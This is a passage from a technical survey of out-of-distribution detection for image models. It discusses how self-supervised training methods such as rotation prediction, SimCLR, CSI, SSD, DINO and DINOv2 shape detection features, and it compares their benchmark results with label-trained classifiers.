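| Nearest-neighbour distance on the original features | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Supervised reader | 1.000 | 0.985 |

This kind of leak doesn't necessarily push a score below 0.5. A trained class at a typical distance from the centre of the ID data should score about 0.5, and a more central one will score lower. When Balachandran deliberately leaked classes from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.78. The highest values came from cats, which lay toward the edge of the training data.

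Balachandran turned the pattern into a test that flags a benchmark when the supervised reader scores at least 0.95 and the better of the two distance scores falls below 0.65. The test caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm among 32 clean cases. It flagged only one of 24 standard pairs of datasets and models, a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. That pair contains no leak, but the two datasets cover similar objects, so distance scores separate them poorly. A large gap between an oracle probe and a detector can therefore come from either a faulty benchmark or a difficult one, and the two scores alone may not be enough to tell which.

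Across 19 settings without a leak, the supervised reader's AUROC was between 0.87 and 1.00. In the settings the preprint tabulates, its lead over the best unsupervised score was usually between 0.02 and 0.10. The lead was only 0.001 for CIFAR-10 against photographs of house numbers, but it reached 0.287 for a held-out newsgroup about Macintosh hardware, where the best unsupervised score was 0.595. In one setting the reader did worse, by 0.021. This is possible because the reader uses only the 77 numbers, while the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores use the original features. The differences therefore isolate the value of supervision less cleanly than Li and colleagues' probe does. Balachandran also withdraws an earlier claim that the gap grows as OOD data become more similar to ID data. The original measure of similarity was itself a detection score, and with an independent measure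 the correlation weakened from −0.79 to −0.035.

Part of the gap arises because an unsupervised detector has no information about the direction in which an OOD class lies. The Mahalanobis score measures how far the class is from the ID data but gives that direction no special weight. Dividing by the spread can also shift weight toward directions that barely separate the two. In four settings that Balachandran examined, between 86% and 94% of the difference between ID and OOD records lay in the tenth of directions with the highest variance. The Mahalanobis score gave between 9% and 27% of its weight to the tenth with the lowest variance, which held at most 0.5% of the difference.

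Li and colleagues observed a similar effect with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. As they gradually replaced the measured covariance with one that treats all directions equally, the model described the ID features less well, but its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD steadily improved. Balachandran found that the same adjustment does not always help. For a text model trained on film reviews, it raised the AUROC on newsgroup posts from 0.868 to 0.908 but lowered it on Multi-NLI sentences from 0.838 to 0.808. The model and its ID data were the same in both tests, so a developer could not have used them to decide which setting to choose.

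## How self-supervised training builds features for detection

A better detection score cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded, but training the encoder on a different task can change what it keeps. Self-supervised features need not follow the boundaries between labelled classes, but they are still selective, because each task requires only some of the information in an image and does not train the network to keep the rest.

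### Four training tasks

In rotation prediction, the developer turns each training image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains the network to identify the angle. The network must encode shapes that have a usual orientation, such as a horse's legs or a car's wheels. It can ignore colour and fine detail wherever shape alone is enough to identify the angle. The task teaches a network little about images that have no usual orientation, such as patches of colon tissue.

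A rotation-based detector rotates a new image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and checks how confidently the network identifies each rotation. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) trained one on CIFAR-10 without labels. Its AUROC was 0.976 on photographs of house numbers and 0.790 on CIFAR-100. After training on ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes, it reached 0.899 on textures but only 0.526 on photographs of places. A likely reason is that most textures have no top or bottom, so the network is unsure how they were rotated, while most scenes have an obvious top and bottom, so it can identify their rotation confidently even though they are out of distribution.

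Contrastive learning makes two altered copies, or views, of each image by random cropping, flipping and recolouring. The network must then pick out each view's partner from among the views of other images, which serve as negatives. In SimCLR, a widely used version, the loss for view $i$ with partner $j$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{e^{u_i\cdot u_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{u_i\cdot u_k/\tau}}$$

Each $u$ is an output vector rescaled to length one, so $u_i\cdot u_k$ measures similarity on a scale from −1 to 1, and $\tau$ is a temperature. Suppose view $i$ is a crop of a muscle image. Its similarity is 0.8 to its partner and 0.2 and −0.4 to two negatives, which are crops of a tumour image and a fat image. With $\tau = 0.5$, the loss is

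$$\mathcal{L}_i=-\log\frac{e^{1.6}}{e^{1.6}+e^{0.4}+e^{-0.8}}=-\log\frac{4.95}{4.95+1.49+0.45}\approx 0.33$$

The network must encode whatever distinguishes this image from the others and survives the alterations. It may ignore anything the alterations change. It may also ignore anything all the training images share, because a shared property does not help it pick out the partner.

Masked image modelling hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in. A masked autoencoder, for example, receives about a quarter of an image's patches and predicts the pixels in the rest. The loss is the average squared error over the set $M$ of hidden pixels:

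$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}(\hat{x}_i-x_i)^2$$

The network must encode layout, texture and colour, since filling in a patch with the wrong tint adds to the error. It can ignore noise that is unpredictable from the surrounding pixels. It may learn little about object classes if nearby colours and textures are enough to fill the gaps.

A related detector uses a diffusion model trained on ID images. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* evaluates a version that hides alternate squares of an 8-by-8 checkerboard, fills them in ten times and scores the difference between the original image and the restored ones. The detector compares images rather than features, so its results give only indirect evidence about the features that masked modelling produces.

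Self-distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In DINO, a well-known version, both networks distribute each image among $K$ "soft classes" that have no meaning in advance. Rafiee, Gholamipoorfard and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling*, used 4,096 of them. The teacher receives only large crops of an image, while the student also receives small ones. For a large crop $x''$ and another crop $x'$ of the same image, the loss is

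$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_t^k(x'')\log p_s^k(x')$$

where $p_t$ and $p_s$ are the softmax outputs of the teacher and student. Training updates the student's weights $\theta_s$ directly. The teacher's weights are a running average of them, $\theta_t \leftarrow m\theta_t+(1-m)\theta_s$, with $m$ between 0 and 1. The two networks could agree trivially by giving every image the same output. DINO prevents this by centring the teacher's outputs and sharpening them with a low temperature.

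To match the teacher, the student must encode what a small crop shows about the whole picture, such as the kind of object the crop belongs to. It can ignore the crop's position and scale, and any blur or recolouring that training adds. Unlike SimCLR, DINO doesn't have to distinguish every image from every other, so it can also ignore differences between images that share a soft class.

### Augmentations and what the features ignore

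The random alterations used in training are called augmentations, and in contrastive learning they largely determine which image changes barely affect the features. In the example above, suppose the muscle crop's partner is a recoloured copy. If the features depended heavily on tint, the similarity between the two might drop from 0.8 to 0.2, and the loss would rise from 0.33 to 0.83. Training therefore pushes the network toward features that do not change with tint. A detector using those features may miss images from a new scanner that mainly makes colours paler.

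Training on recoloured images encourages the network to discard colour, but it may not discard all of it. The recolouring covers a limited range, so a stronger colour shift may still change the features. Many detectors also use features from a layer before the one where the loss is applied, and these may retain more colour information.

Tack and colleagues measured how the choice of augmentations affects detection. They trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, treated the other nine as OOD, and averaged the results.

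| Training procedure | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SimCLR with its usual augmentations | 0.879 |
| Without random cropping | 0.557 |
| Without colour jitter | 0.788 |
| Without random conversion to grey | 0.784 |
| With rotated copies added as matching views | 0.765 |
| With rotated copies added as negatives | 0.943 |

Removing either colour augmentation worsened detection by about nine points. Without them, a network can match two crops of the same photograph by colour and learn less about shape. But every OOD image in this test came from the same collection as the ID images, so the test measures how much ignoring colour helps when the shift is semantic, but not how much it hurts detection when the shift is in colour.

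The last two rows use the same rotated images. Training the network to match a photograph with its rotated copy removes information about orientation and makes detection worse, while training it to keep the two apart preserves that information. Keeping them apart is the main idea of CSI, short for "contrasting shifted instances".

CSI makes four rotated versions of every image, including the original at 0 degrees, and treats them as four different images. Two crops of the upright image still form a matching pair, but a crop of the upside-down version is a negative for them. A second output layer learns to predict the rotation. On the test above, ordinary SimCLR scored 0.879. Adding the rotated negatives raised this to 0.916, and also adding rotation prediction raised it to 0.943.

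At test time, CSI finds the training image most similar to the new one. It multiplies that similarity by the length of the new image's output vector, which tends to be greater for familiar images:

$$s(x)=\max_m \mathrm{sim}\big(z(x_m),z(x)\big)\cdot\lVert z(x)\rVert$$

Here $z$ is the output before rescaling, sim is cosine similarity, and a high score means the image looks ID. The full method sums this score over the four rotations and includes the confidence of the rotation predictor.

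Tack and colleagues also propose a way to choose the transformation using only ID data. They train an ordinary SimCLR model and measure how well it separates original images from transformed ones. Rotation was the easiest to detect, with an AUROC of 0.852, followed by shuffling the parts of the image at 0.838. These two were also the most useful as negatives. For the other transformations, ease of detection was a less reliable guide to usefulness. Cutting out a patch was easier to detect than added noise, but noise improved the detector more.

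The best transformation depends on the data. With textures as ID images and photographs of textiles as OOD, using rotated copies as negatives made detection worse than plain SimCLR, while noisy copies improved it. A rotated texture is still an ordinary texture, so training the network to treat it as OOD is counterproductive. Rotation would probably cause the same problem with tissue slides.

On ordinary photographs, CSI was competitive with detectors that use labels. After training on unlabelled CIFAR-10, it had an AUROC of 0.892 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.858 for the MSP of a labelled classifier. With ImageNet-30 as the ID data, CSI did better on five of eight OOD datasets, including food (0.892 against 0.798) and textures (0.969 against 0.901). The labelled classifier did better on pets, a broad collection of objects, and places (0.905 against 0.783). The two detectors differ in both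 features and score, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing labels.

Tack and colleagues also found that two popular OOD datasets contained traces of faulty resizing, which made their images easy to detect from simple image statistics. On a corrected version of one of them, the scene dataset LSUN, CSI's AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.903 and the rotation detector's from 0.892 to 0.777. Early results on the faulty versions therefore overstate how well these detectors recognize unfamiliar content.

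### SSD

Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, showed that a simpler detector could also work well without labels. SSD, for "self-supervised outlier detection", combines SimCLR's training with the Mahalanobis score. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the unlabelled ID images into a training set and a smaller calibration set.
2. Attach a small projection head to an encoder $f$ and train both on the training set with the contrastive loss above.
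3. Remove the projection head. Pass each training image through the encoder and rescale its features to length one, $z=f(x)/\lVert f(x)\rVert$.
4. Compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of all these vectors together.
5. Score a new image by its squared distance from the mean, $s(x)=(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$.
6. Flag the image if its score exceeds the value that accepts the desired share of calibration images, such as 95%.

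SSD needs no labels because it uses one mean for the whole dataset instead of one per class. Sehwag and colleagues also tried dividing the features into clusters, each with its own mean and covariance. Using several clusters improved detection with features from earlier layers. Features from the last block of the network gave the best detection overall, and they worked best with a single cluster.

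Dividing by the covariance was important because the directions in which the ID features varied most dominate ordinary Euclidean distance, but were the least useful for separating CIFAR-10 (ID) from CIFAR-100 (OOD). In Balachandran's later experiments, most of the difference between ID and OOD records lay in high-variance directions. These findings are compatible because the average difference along a direction can be large but still small compared with the spread along it.

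The temperature $\tau$ also affected detection. If the similarities in the muscle example stay the same but $\tau$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the loss drops from 0.33 to about 0.002, so training has almost nothing left to improve. Sehwag and colleagues found that AUROC on CIFAR-100 fell from 0.895 at a temperature of 0.5 to 0.855 at 0.1 and 0.667 at 0.001.

For their main comparison, they trained a second ResNet-50 with labels for the same 500 epochs and applied the Mahalanobis score to its features.

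| ID data | OOD data | SSD, no labels | Labelled features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.906 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Places | 0.952 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.696 | 0.553 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.949 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 0.829 | 0.988 |
| STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.948 | 0.840 |
| STL-10 | Places | 0.883 | 0.649 |

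SSD was better in 13 of the 18 pairs that used these three ID datasets, equal in two and worse in three. Its advantage was greatest on STL-10, which has only 5,000 labelled training images. Adding 10,000 unlabelled images to SSD's training set raised its AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.947 to 0.994. Sehwag and colleagues also tested ImageNet, but two of their tables show the SSD and supervised results in opposite columns, so it is unclear which did better.

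The comparison measures the features fairly only to the extent that the Mahalanobis score suits both networks. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the labelled network reached 0.780 with MSP, well above both its own Mahalanobis result and SSD's 0.696. With house numbers as OOD instead, SSD scored higher, at 0.949 against 0.789 for MSP. Averaged over the four pairings of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each other and with house numbers, SSD scored 0.887 and MSP 0.856.

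SSD has an advantage when the available labels are broad. Sehwag and colleagues merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into either five or two groups and retrained the supervised detectors on the merged labels. The detectors' performance on CIFAR-100 fell substantially, as one would expect if a network keeps only the information it needs to separate its classes. SSD does not use labels, so merging them does not affect it.

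Training without labels does not by itself ensure good OOD detection. An autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, had an AUROC of 0.025 when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers. It almost always ranked the house numbers as more familiar than the ID photographs. On the same test, a rotation-based network reached 0.979 and SSD reached 0.996. With CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, the rotation-based network's AUROC fell to 0.501, about chance level.

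### Two early attempts to explain the gains

Most benchmarks compare a few fixed datasets, so they show little about how detection changes as OOD inputs move away from the ID data. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance of Self-Supervised Learning in a Controllable Environment* (Park, Jo and colleagues, 2020) varied this distance. In its simplest test, the ID data were points from two classes in a plane, and the OOD points lay on a circle whose radius grew in 50 steps from the size of the ID data to 5.9 times that size. For images, it blended ID and OOD photographs in different proportions. For text, it replaced sentences in English and French documents with Vietnamese ones.

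Adding a self-supervised task usually improved detection, and the benefit tended to be greatest when OOD inputs were close to the ID data. In experiments with points in the plane, models with and without the added task detected OOD points at the largest radius equally well if they used a distance-based loss or score. With an ordinary classifier and a confidence score, moving the OOD points farther away did not make them easier to detect. For blended images, AUROC generally rose as the OOD photograph made up more of the blend, and it rose faster with self-supervision.

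These experiments tested self-supervision as an addition to labels. For the points and images, Park and colleagues trained each network on its classes and a self-supervised task together. For text, they took a model pretrained without labels and fine-tuned it to distinguish English from French. Better classification may explain part of the gain on images. Adding BYOL, a method that matches views without using negatives, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 76.2% to 78.4%, and Vaze and colleagues later found that better classifiers tend to be better detectors. Blended photographs are also artificial OOD inputs, since a half-transparent house number over a dog is unlike a typical image from either source.

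Chen, Zhu and Dai (2021) argue in *Understanding the Role of Self-Supervised Learning in Out-of-Distribution Detection Task* that a good detector needs a large overall feature space, to leave room for OOD inputs, and a small region within it for ID inputs. Training a classifier limits the overall space. The loss moves features only along the directions that the output layer uses, while weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, shrinks the rest. A network with ten classes therefore ends up with features that occupy about nine dimensions, even if each feature vector contains 128 numbers. The count is nine because the ten class directions sum to roughly zero.

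A rotation task with four possible answers adds three more dimensions:

$$(10-1)+(4-1)=12$$

Chen and colleagues found exactly these ranks, 9 and 12, in networks with a linear layer just before the output, the design their proof covers. The limit was less sharp in ordinary networks but became clearer as the networks grew wider.

They then trained three networks on the CIFAR-10 labels to try to separate the two effects. The first also learned to predict shifts of a single pixel, which enlarged the overall space but did not shrink the ID region. The second also received rotated images during training, but had no rotation task. These images affected only the running averages that the network uses to normalize its features, which shrank the ID region. The third also had the full rotation task.

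| Network | Larger overall space | Smaller ID region | Average AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | No | No | 0.907 | 43.8% |
| With one-pixel shifts to predict | Yes | No | 0.918 | 38.5% |
| With rotated images but no rotation task | No | Yes | 0.949 | 21.1% |
| With rotation prediction | Yes | Yes | 0.965 | 16.0% |

The third row accounts for about 70% of the total gain in AUROC, though its network had no self-supervised loss. Much of the benefit attributed to rotation prediction may therefore come from how rotated images change normalization. The number of dimensions is only a rough guide to what a detector can find, because the three additional dimensions separate rotations and a new scanner might not change any of them. The explanation also does not apply directly to SSD, which has no class labels to restrict its features.

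### What later work found

Rafiee and colleagues replaced contrastive learning with DINO and added negative examples, which the student learned to spread evenly over the soft classes. With rotated ImageNet photographs as the negatives, their method beat SSD's published results on 15 of 16 dataset pairs. These results don't isolate the effect of training on ID data, because ImageNet supplied both the additional images and some of the OOD datasets. On the difficult pairing of CIFAR-100 as ID with CIFAR-10 as OOD, their method scored 0.700, almost the same as SSD's 0.696 and higher than CSI's 0.589.

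Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) argue in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* that cherry-picked augmentations have created an "illusion of success" in anomaly detection, a related task in which the ID data are called normal. A developer who knows that the anomalies will be small defects can choose a transformation that resembles them. In *CutPaste* (Li, Sohn and colleagues, 2021), for instance, a network learns to recognize images in which a patch has been moved, which is intended to help it find local defects. This is reasonable when the developer knows what to look for, but success on those defects is little evidence that the method will detect other kinds of anomalies.

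*Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) proposes choosing augmentation settings automatically, using an unlabelled validation set that contains both normal and anomalous images. A developer may not have any of the anomalous images before release. CSI's test of candidate transformations needs only ID images, although someone must still supply the list of candidates.

Success with images has not carried over to all kinds of data. Mai, Davies and Griffin (2023) tried several self-supervised tasks on 26 tabular datasets and found no improvement over applying the detectors to the raw inputs. Rotation and cropping rely on known facts about photographs, such as that a cropped photo of a dog still shows a dog, and there are no obvious equivalents for a row of medical measurements.

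The basic design of SSD remains in use. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also combines contrastive features with Mahalanobis distances, but measures distance to several clusters that it finds with a nearest-neighbour graph. Later tests have confirmed part of the original case for such detectors. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* retrained SimCLR networks from scratch on unlabelled ID images. The networks detected far-OOD datasets well and held-out CIFAR classes reasonably well, but did only slightly better than chance on held-out facial expressions and car models. The poor results contradict the broader suggestion that labels are unnecessary. All these networks learned from the ID dataset alone, whereas many newer detectors take their features from large models pretrained on far more varied images.

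## Frozen self-supervised models compared with label-trained classifiers

A frozen DINOv2 model differs from a ResNet-50 trained on tissue labels in its training objective, its architecture, its more varied pretraining data and its lack of fine-tuning on the ID classes. If replacing the ResNet-50 with DINOv2 improves detection, any of these four differences could be the reason. The studies below each hold some of them fixed.

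### Same data and architecture, different objectives

In *Do We Really Need to Learn Representations from In-domain Data*, Xiao, Yan and Amit (2021) asked whether a developer could avoid training an encoder on the ID data. They used two ResNet-50 networks trained on the same ImageNet photographs, one without labels, using a later version of SimCLR, and the other to classify the images. They did not train the self-supervised encoder further. To detect images unlike CIFAR-10, they enlarged the CIFAR-10 photographs, clustered their features, and measured the Mahalanobis distance from each new image to the nearest cluster.

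The table gives the AUROC of both networks, along with published results for CSI, which trains its encoder on CIFAR-10 itself. LSUN and ImageNet are the versions with corrected resizing.

| OOD data | ImageNet, no labels | ImageNet, labels | CSI, trained on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 0.983 | 0.863 | 0.998 |
| LSUN scenes | 0.929 | 0.699 | 0.903 |
| ImageNet photographs | 0.918 | 0.768 | 0.933 |
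| CIFAR-100 | 0.817 | 0.704 | 0.892 |

The self-supervised features did much better on all four datasets, and also when the ID images were larger photographs of subjects such as birds, dogs or flowers. Xiao and colleagues suggest that a classifier mainly keeps information related to the ImageNet labels, which may not help with images from another source.

Neither network was trained on CIFAR-10 labels, so this does not compare them with a label-space detector. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Tack and colleagues tested, even when scored with MSP, did better than either ImageNet network on CIFAR-100, the dataset most like CIFAR-10. The two networks may also differ in more than their objective, since contrastive training often involves longer schedules and carefully chosen augmentations.

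### Same architecture, different pretraining

Newer self-supervised models have been trained on different image collections, which makes their training objectives harder to compare. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared DINO, DINOv2, a masked autoencoder (MAE) and three CLIP-type models. All six were vision transformers of the same size class, ViT-B, and none was fine-tuned. With ImageNet-1K as the ID data, the researchers used nearest-neighbour distance for the first three models and the best of four scores for each CLIP-type model.

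DINOv2 performed best, with an average FPR@95 of 29.27% on iNaturalist, Textures and two collections of scenes, compared with 54.23% for SigCLIP, one of the CLIP models. Zhao and colleagues credit DINOv2's training, which combines self-distillation with masked image modelling and so encourages the network to keep fine detail. The captions that CLIP models learn from describe an image only as a whole. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the models also differed in their pretraining data. For example, DINOv2 was trained on about a hundred times as many images as DINO.

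Their average of 8.9% for DINOv2 on two datasets meant to be especially difficult, ImageNet-O and NINCO, is hard to reconcile with later work. ImageNet-O contains photographs from classes outside ImageNet-1K that a ResNet-50 confidently mistook for known classes. NINCO's creators checked every photograph for ImageNet objects. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) reports 57.55% on ImageNet-O with the same score and a DINOv2 model of the same size. The 29.27% figure is therefore a safer guide to DINOv2's performance.

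Ding and colleagues also come closer to separating the effects of objective and data, because some of their encoders differ in only one or two respects. They tested three scores that need no labels: nearest-neighbour distance, the residual (the distance part of ViM), and their own likelihood score, which comes from a diffusion model trained on the features of ID images instead of their pixels.

The likelihood score uses an equation that gradually moves a feature vector $z(0)$ to a point $z(1)$ in a simple noise distribution, where the density has a known formula. The density of the original features is then

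$$\log p_0(z(0)) = \log p_1(z(1)) + \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot f(z(t),t)\,dt$$

Here $f$ is the velocity of the movement, and the integral corrects for how much the movement stretches or compresses the space. Suppose ID inputs have a single feature with a standard deviation of 2, and the movement halves every value to produce standard normal noise. A feature value of 2 moves to 1, where the noise density is 0.242. Halving packs the values twice as tightly, so the original density at 2 is half as high, or 0.121.

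When the same kind of model was trained on CIFAR-10 pixels, it showed the familiar failure of giving photographs of house numbers higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images. It separated the two groups better when it used a classifier's features. With DINOv2 features, the versions that modelled ID data more accurately were also better at detecting OOD images. Li and colleagues had found that pixel models got worse at detection as they became more accurate beyond a certain level. Their objection to using density as a score still holds in principle, but the problem seems less serious when the features already group images by content.

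The next table shows each encoder's average AUROC on four OOD datasets, with ImageNet-1K as ID. All five encoders are ViT-B models, and the data column follows Ding and colleagues' list.

| Encoder | Labels in training | Pretraining data | Nearest neighbour | Residual | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | No | ImageNet-1K | 0.666 | 0.655 | 0.638 |
| DINO | No | ImageNet-1K | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.872 |
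| DINOv2 | No | 142 million images | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.932 |
| DeiT | Yes | ImageNet-21K | 0.855 | 0.842 | 0.829 |
| ViT | Yes | ImageNet-21K | 0.925 | 0.927 | 0.952 |

For the self-supervised models, the choice of encoder affected results much more than the choice of detection score. MAE and DINO used the same architecture and the same training images, without labels, yet DINO's average was 0.21 to 0.25 higher. The difference was largest on iNaturalist, where all three scores did worse than chance with MAE features but reached 0.87 to 0.93 with DINO features. On Textures, where surface patterns matter most, MAE did respectably, at 0.89 to 0.90. Knowing that an encoder was trained without labels is therefore not enough to predict how well a detector will work, because the features of such encoders vary too widely.

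DINO also outperformed DeiT, a label-trained classifier, with every score. According to the list, DeiT had more pretraining data than DINO, but DeiT's developers introduced it as a model trained on ImageNet-1K alone, which would mean the two had equal data. Either way, DINO's advantage did not come from a larger dataset.

The other classifier, ViT, was about as good as DINOv2 with two of the scores and better with the likelihood score. Some of its lead may come from pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which is also the source of the images in ImageNet-O and ImageNet-OOD. ImageNet-O accounts for about two thirds of ViT's lead over DINOv2 on the likelihood score. Scores that also use the ID labels or logits raised ViT's average to as much as 0.964.

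DINOv2 was pretrained on more varied data than DINO and with a different training procedure. These changes raised the AUROC on iNaturalist to 0.99 but lowered it on Textures from 0.94–0.98 to 0.92–0.94.

Pretraining data had an even clearer effect on medical images. Ding and colleagues used microscope images from PatchCamelyon, treating normal tissue as ID and tumour tissue as OOD. With nearest-neighbour distance, a DINO model trained on natural photographs had an AUROC of only 0.608, while two self-supervised encoders trained on tissue images reached 0.853 and 0.884. The encoder that scored 0.853 was smaller than the DINO model, so size does not explain its advantage. However, the two tissue encoders were probably trained on some tumour images, even though the detector's stored examples were all of normal tissue.

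### The same model before and after fine-tuning

The effect of fine-tuning is easier to isolate, because researchers can compare the same pretrained model before and after it. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet-1K and found that detection worsened on three of their four standard OOD datasets. They had expected fine-tuning to help, as earlier work had found with other models.

In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) compared frozen self-supervised models with label-trained classifiers on eight datasets that each cover a single visual domain: colon tissue, kidney tissue, satellite images, clothing, food, rocks, yoga poses and waste. They held out about a third of each dataset's classes as in-domain OOD. The out-of-domain images were digits, house numbers, textures, scenes, three collections of small photographs, and chest X-rays. Their FPR@95 is the share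 of ID images flagged as OOD at the threshold that detects 95% of OOD images. All results below use the Mahalanobis score and are averages over the eight datasets.

| Encoder | Out-of-domain FPR@95 | Out-of-domain AUROC | In-domain FPR@95 | In-domain AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.09% | 0.996 | 81.21% | 0.623 |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 22.30% | 0.914 | 68.30% | 0.727 |
| ResNet-50, label-trained | 25.55% | 0.912 | 70.12% | 0.724 |
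| ResNet-50, supervised contrastive | 32.02% | 0.859 | 80.76% | 0.602 |

Both DINOv2 rows use the same small transformer, ViT-S/14, with the same starting weights. Out of every 1,000 ordinary images, the frozen version would flag about 11 as coming from another domain, and the fine-tuned version about 223. Yang and colleagues attribute the increase to domain-sensitivity collapse and found that the error generally rose as fine-tuning continued.

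The fine-tuned DINOv2 did only about three points better than the label-trained ResNet-50, which had started from ImageNet weights. Their differences in architecture, pretraining data and pretraining objective therefore mattered little on average once both networks had been trained on the labels of a narrow dataset. Supervised contrastive training did not help either, although it had greatly improved nearest-neighbour detection for Sun and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Here it raised the out-of-domain error even with nearest-neighbour distance, from 34.98% to 44.39%.

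For unseen classes in the same domain, the order reverses and label-trained networks do better. The frozen model would have to flag about 81% of ID images to catch 95% of the OOD ones, while random guessing would flag about 95%. Features learned without labels do not necessarily contain the information needed to tell classes apart. The label-trained networks still rejected more than two thirds of ID images, which is too many for practical use. Other scores lowered the error only slightly, with ViM on the fine-tuned DINOv2 reaching 64.10%.

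The frozen detector still used labels, since its Mahalanobis score uses the ID class means. Yang and colleagues report only this score for the frozen model, although the choice of score had a large effect for the fine-tuned DINOv2, where MSP more than doubled the out-of-domain error, to 52.47%.

Pretraining data may explain some of the frozen model's success, since most of the out-of-domain datasets contain photographs of the kind a large image collection probably includes. Yang and colleagues included the chest X-rays to see how the model handled images outside DINOv2's pretraining domain. If all eight OOD datasets counted equally toward the 1.09% average, the error on the X-rays was at most 8.7%, still far below the fine-tuned model's overall error on its eight datasets. The poor in-domain result may also depend on pretraining. In Ding and colleagues' test, encoders trained on tissue images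 separated tumours from normal tissue much better than one trained on natural photographs.

### Matching the score to the representation

Comparisons of encoders can mislead if the chosen score suits one of them. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured how much this matters by applying 21 scores to 56 ResNet-50 models, all trained on ImageNet. Some models had undergone adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network. Others had used unusual augmentations or longer, more elaborate training schedules. Another group had trained with contrastive or related methods, some without labels, before receiving a label-trained head. The eight OOD datasets ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and artificial images.

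The researchers then found that the kind of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variation in AUROC. The particular pairing of model and score accounted for another 21%, more than either the model or the score did separately. When they left out the near-OOD data, on which every score performed poorly, the pairing's share rose to 33%.

Several of the highest-ranked scores depend on how the network was trained. SCALE, which rescales a network's activations before computing the energy score, had the best average rank. ReAct, a related method, clips unusually high activations. Both gave their best or nearly their best results with the standard ResNet-50 that researchers usually use to test new scores. Strong regularization, such as training on blends of two images, changes the activations that these methods adjust, and the methods' results varied widely between models.

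GRAM, which uses statistics from several layers of the network, was more consistent and had the second-best average rank. Its AUROC averaged only 1.7 points lower than with the standard model. For networks trained in unusual ways, Krumpl and colleagues recommend scores based on distances or feature statistics, including GRAM, nearest-neighbour distance and relative Mahalanobis. They tuned scores with adjustable settings on validation data that included OOD images, so a developer without such images might see different results.

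Their data also help explain why MSP depends so much on the classifier. They measured AUROC separately for ID images that the network had classified correctly and for those it had misclassified:

| Score | OOD against correctly classified ID | OOD against misclassified ID |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.897 | 0.897 |

MSP scores inputs that the classifier gets wrong as if they were unfamiliar, while GRAM is unaffected by these errors. A more accurate classifier makes fewer of them, which should help MSP, but accuracy alone did not predict good detection. Mean AUROC across all the scores rose with accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and then fell slightly. Most of the models below that level had undergone adversarial training, which lowers accuracy. The correlation that Vaze and colleagues found across architectures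 therefore does not hold across different ways of training one architecture.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for properties of the features that predict which score to use. They focused on neural collapse, a pattern that often develops late in classifier training. In this pattern, the features of each class gather tightly around their mean, the class means spread out evenly, and the weights of the linear head line up with those means. Scores that compared an input with class means or with the boundaries between classes worked best when the collapse was strong, while scores based on gradients or on the overall shape of the feature distribution did better when it was weaker.

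These measurements can guide the choice of score without any OOD data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained a simple predictor on results from VGG-13, a convolutional network, and used it to recommend scores for another, ResNet-18. The performance gap between the best recommended score and the best available score was 51% to 84% smaller than the gap for the best fixed choice of score.

The method would need changes before it could be used to recommend scores for a frozen self-supervised model, because some of the measurements use the weights of a label-trained head, which such a model lacks. The study also cannot show whether architecture explains why different scores worked best for its transformers and its convolutional networks, because the transformers started from pretrained weights while VGG-13 was trained from scratch.

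### OOD images from inside ImageNet

Most ImageNet benchmarks take their OOD images from other collections, so a detector can detect differences in how the collections were gathered. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) avoid much of this problem in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, a benchmark made from labelling errors in ImageNet's own validation set.

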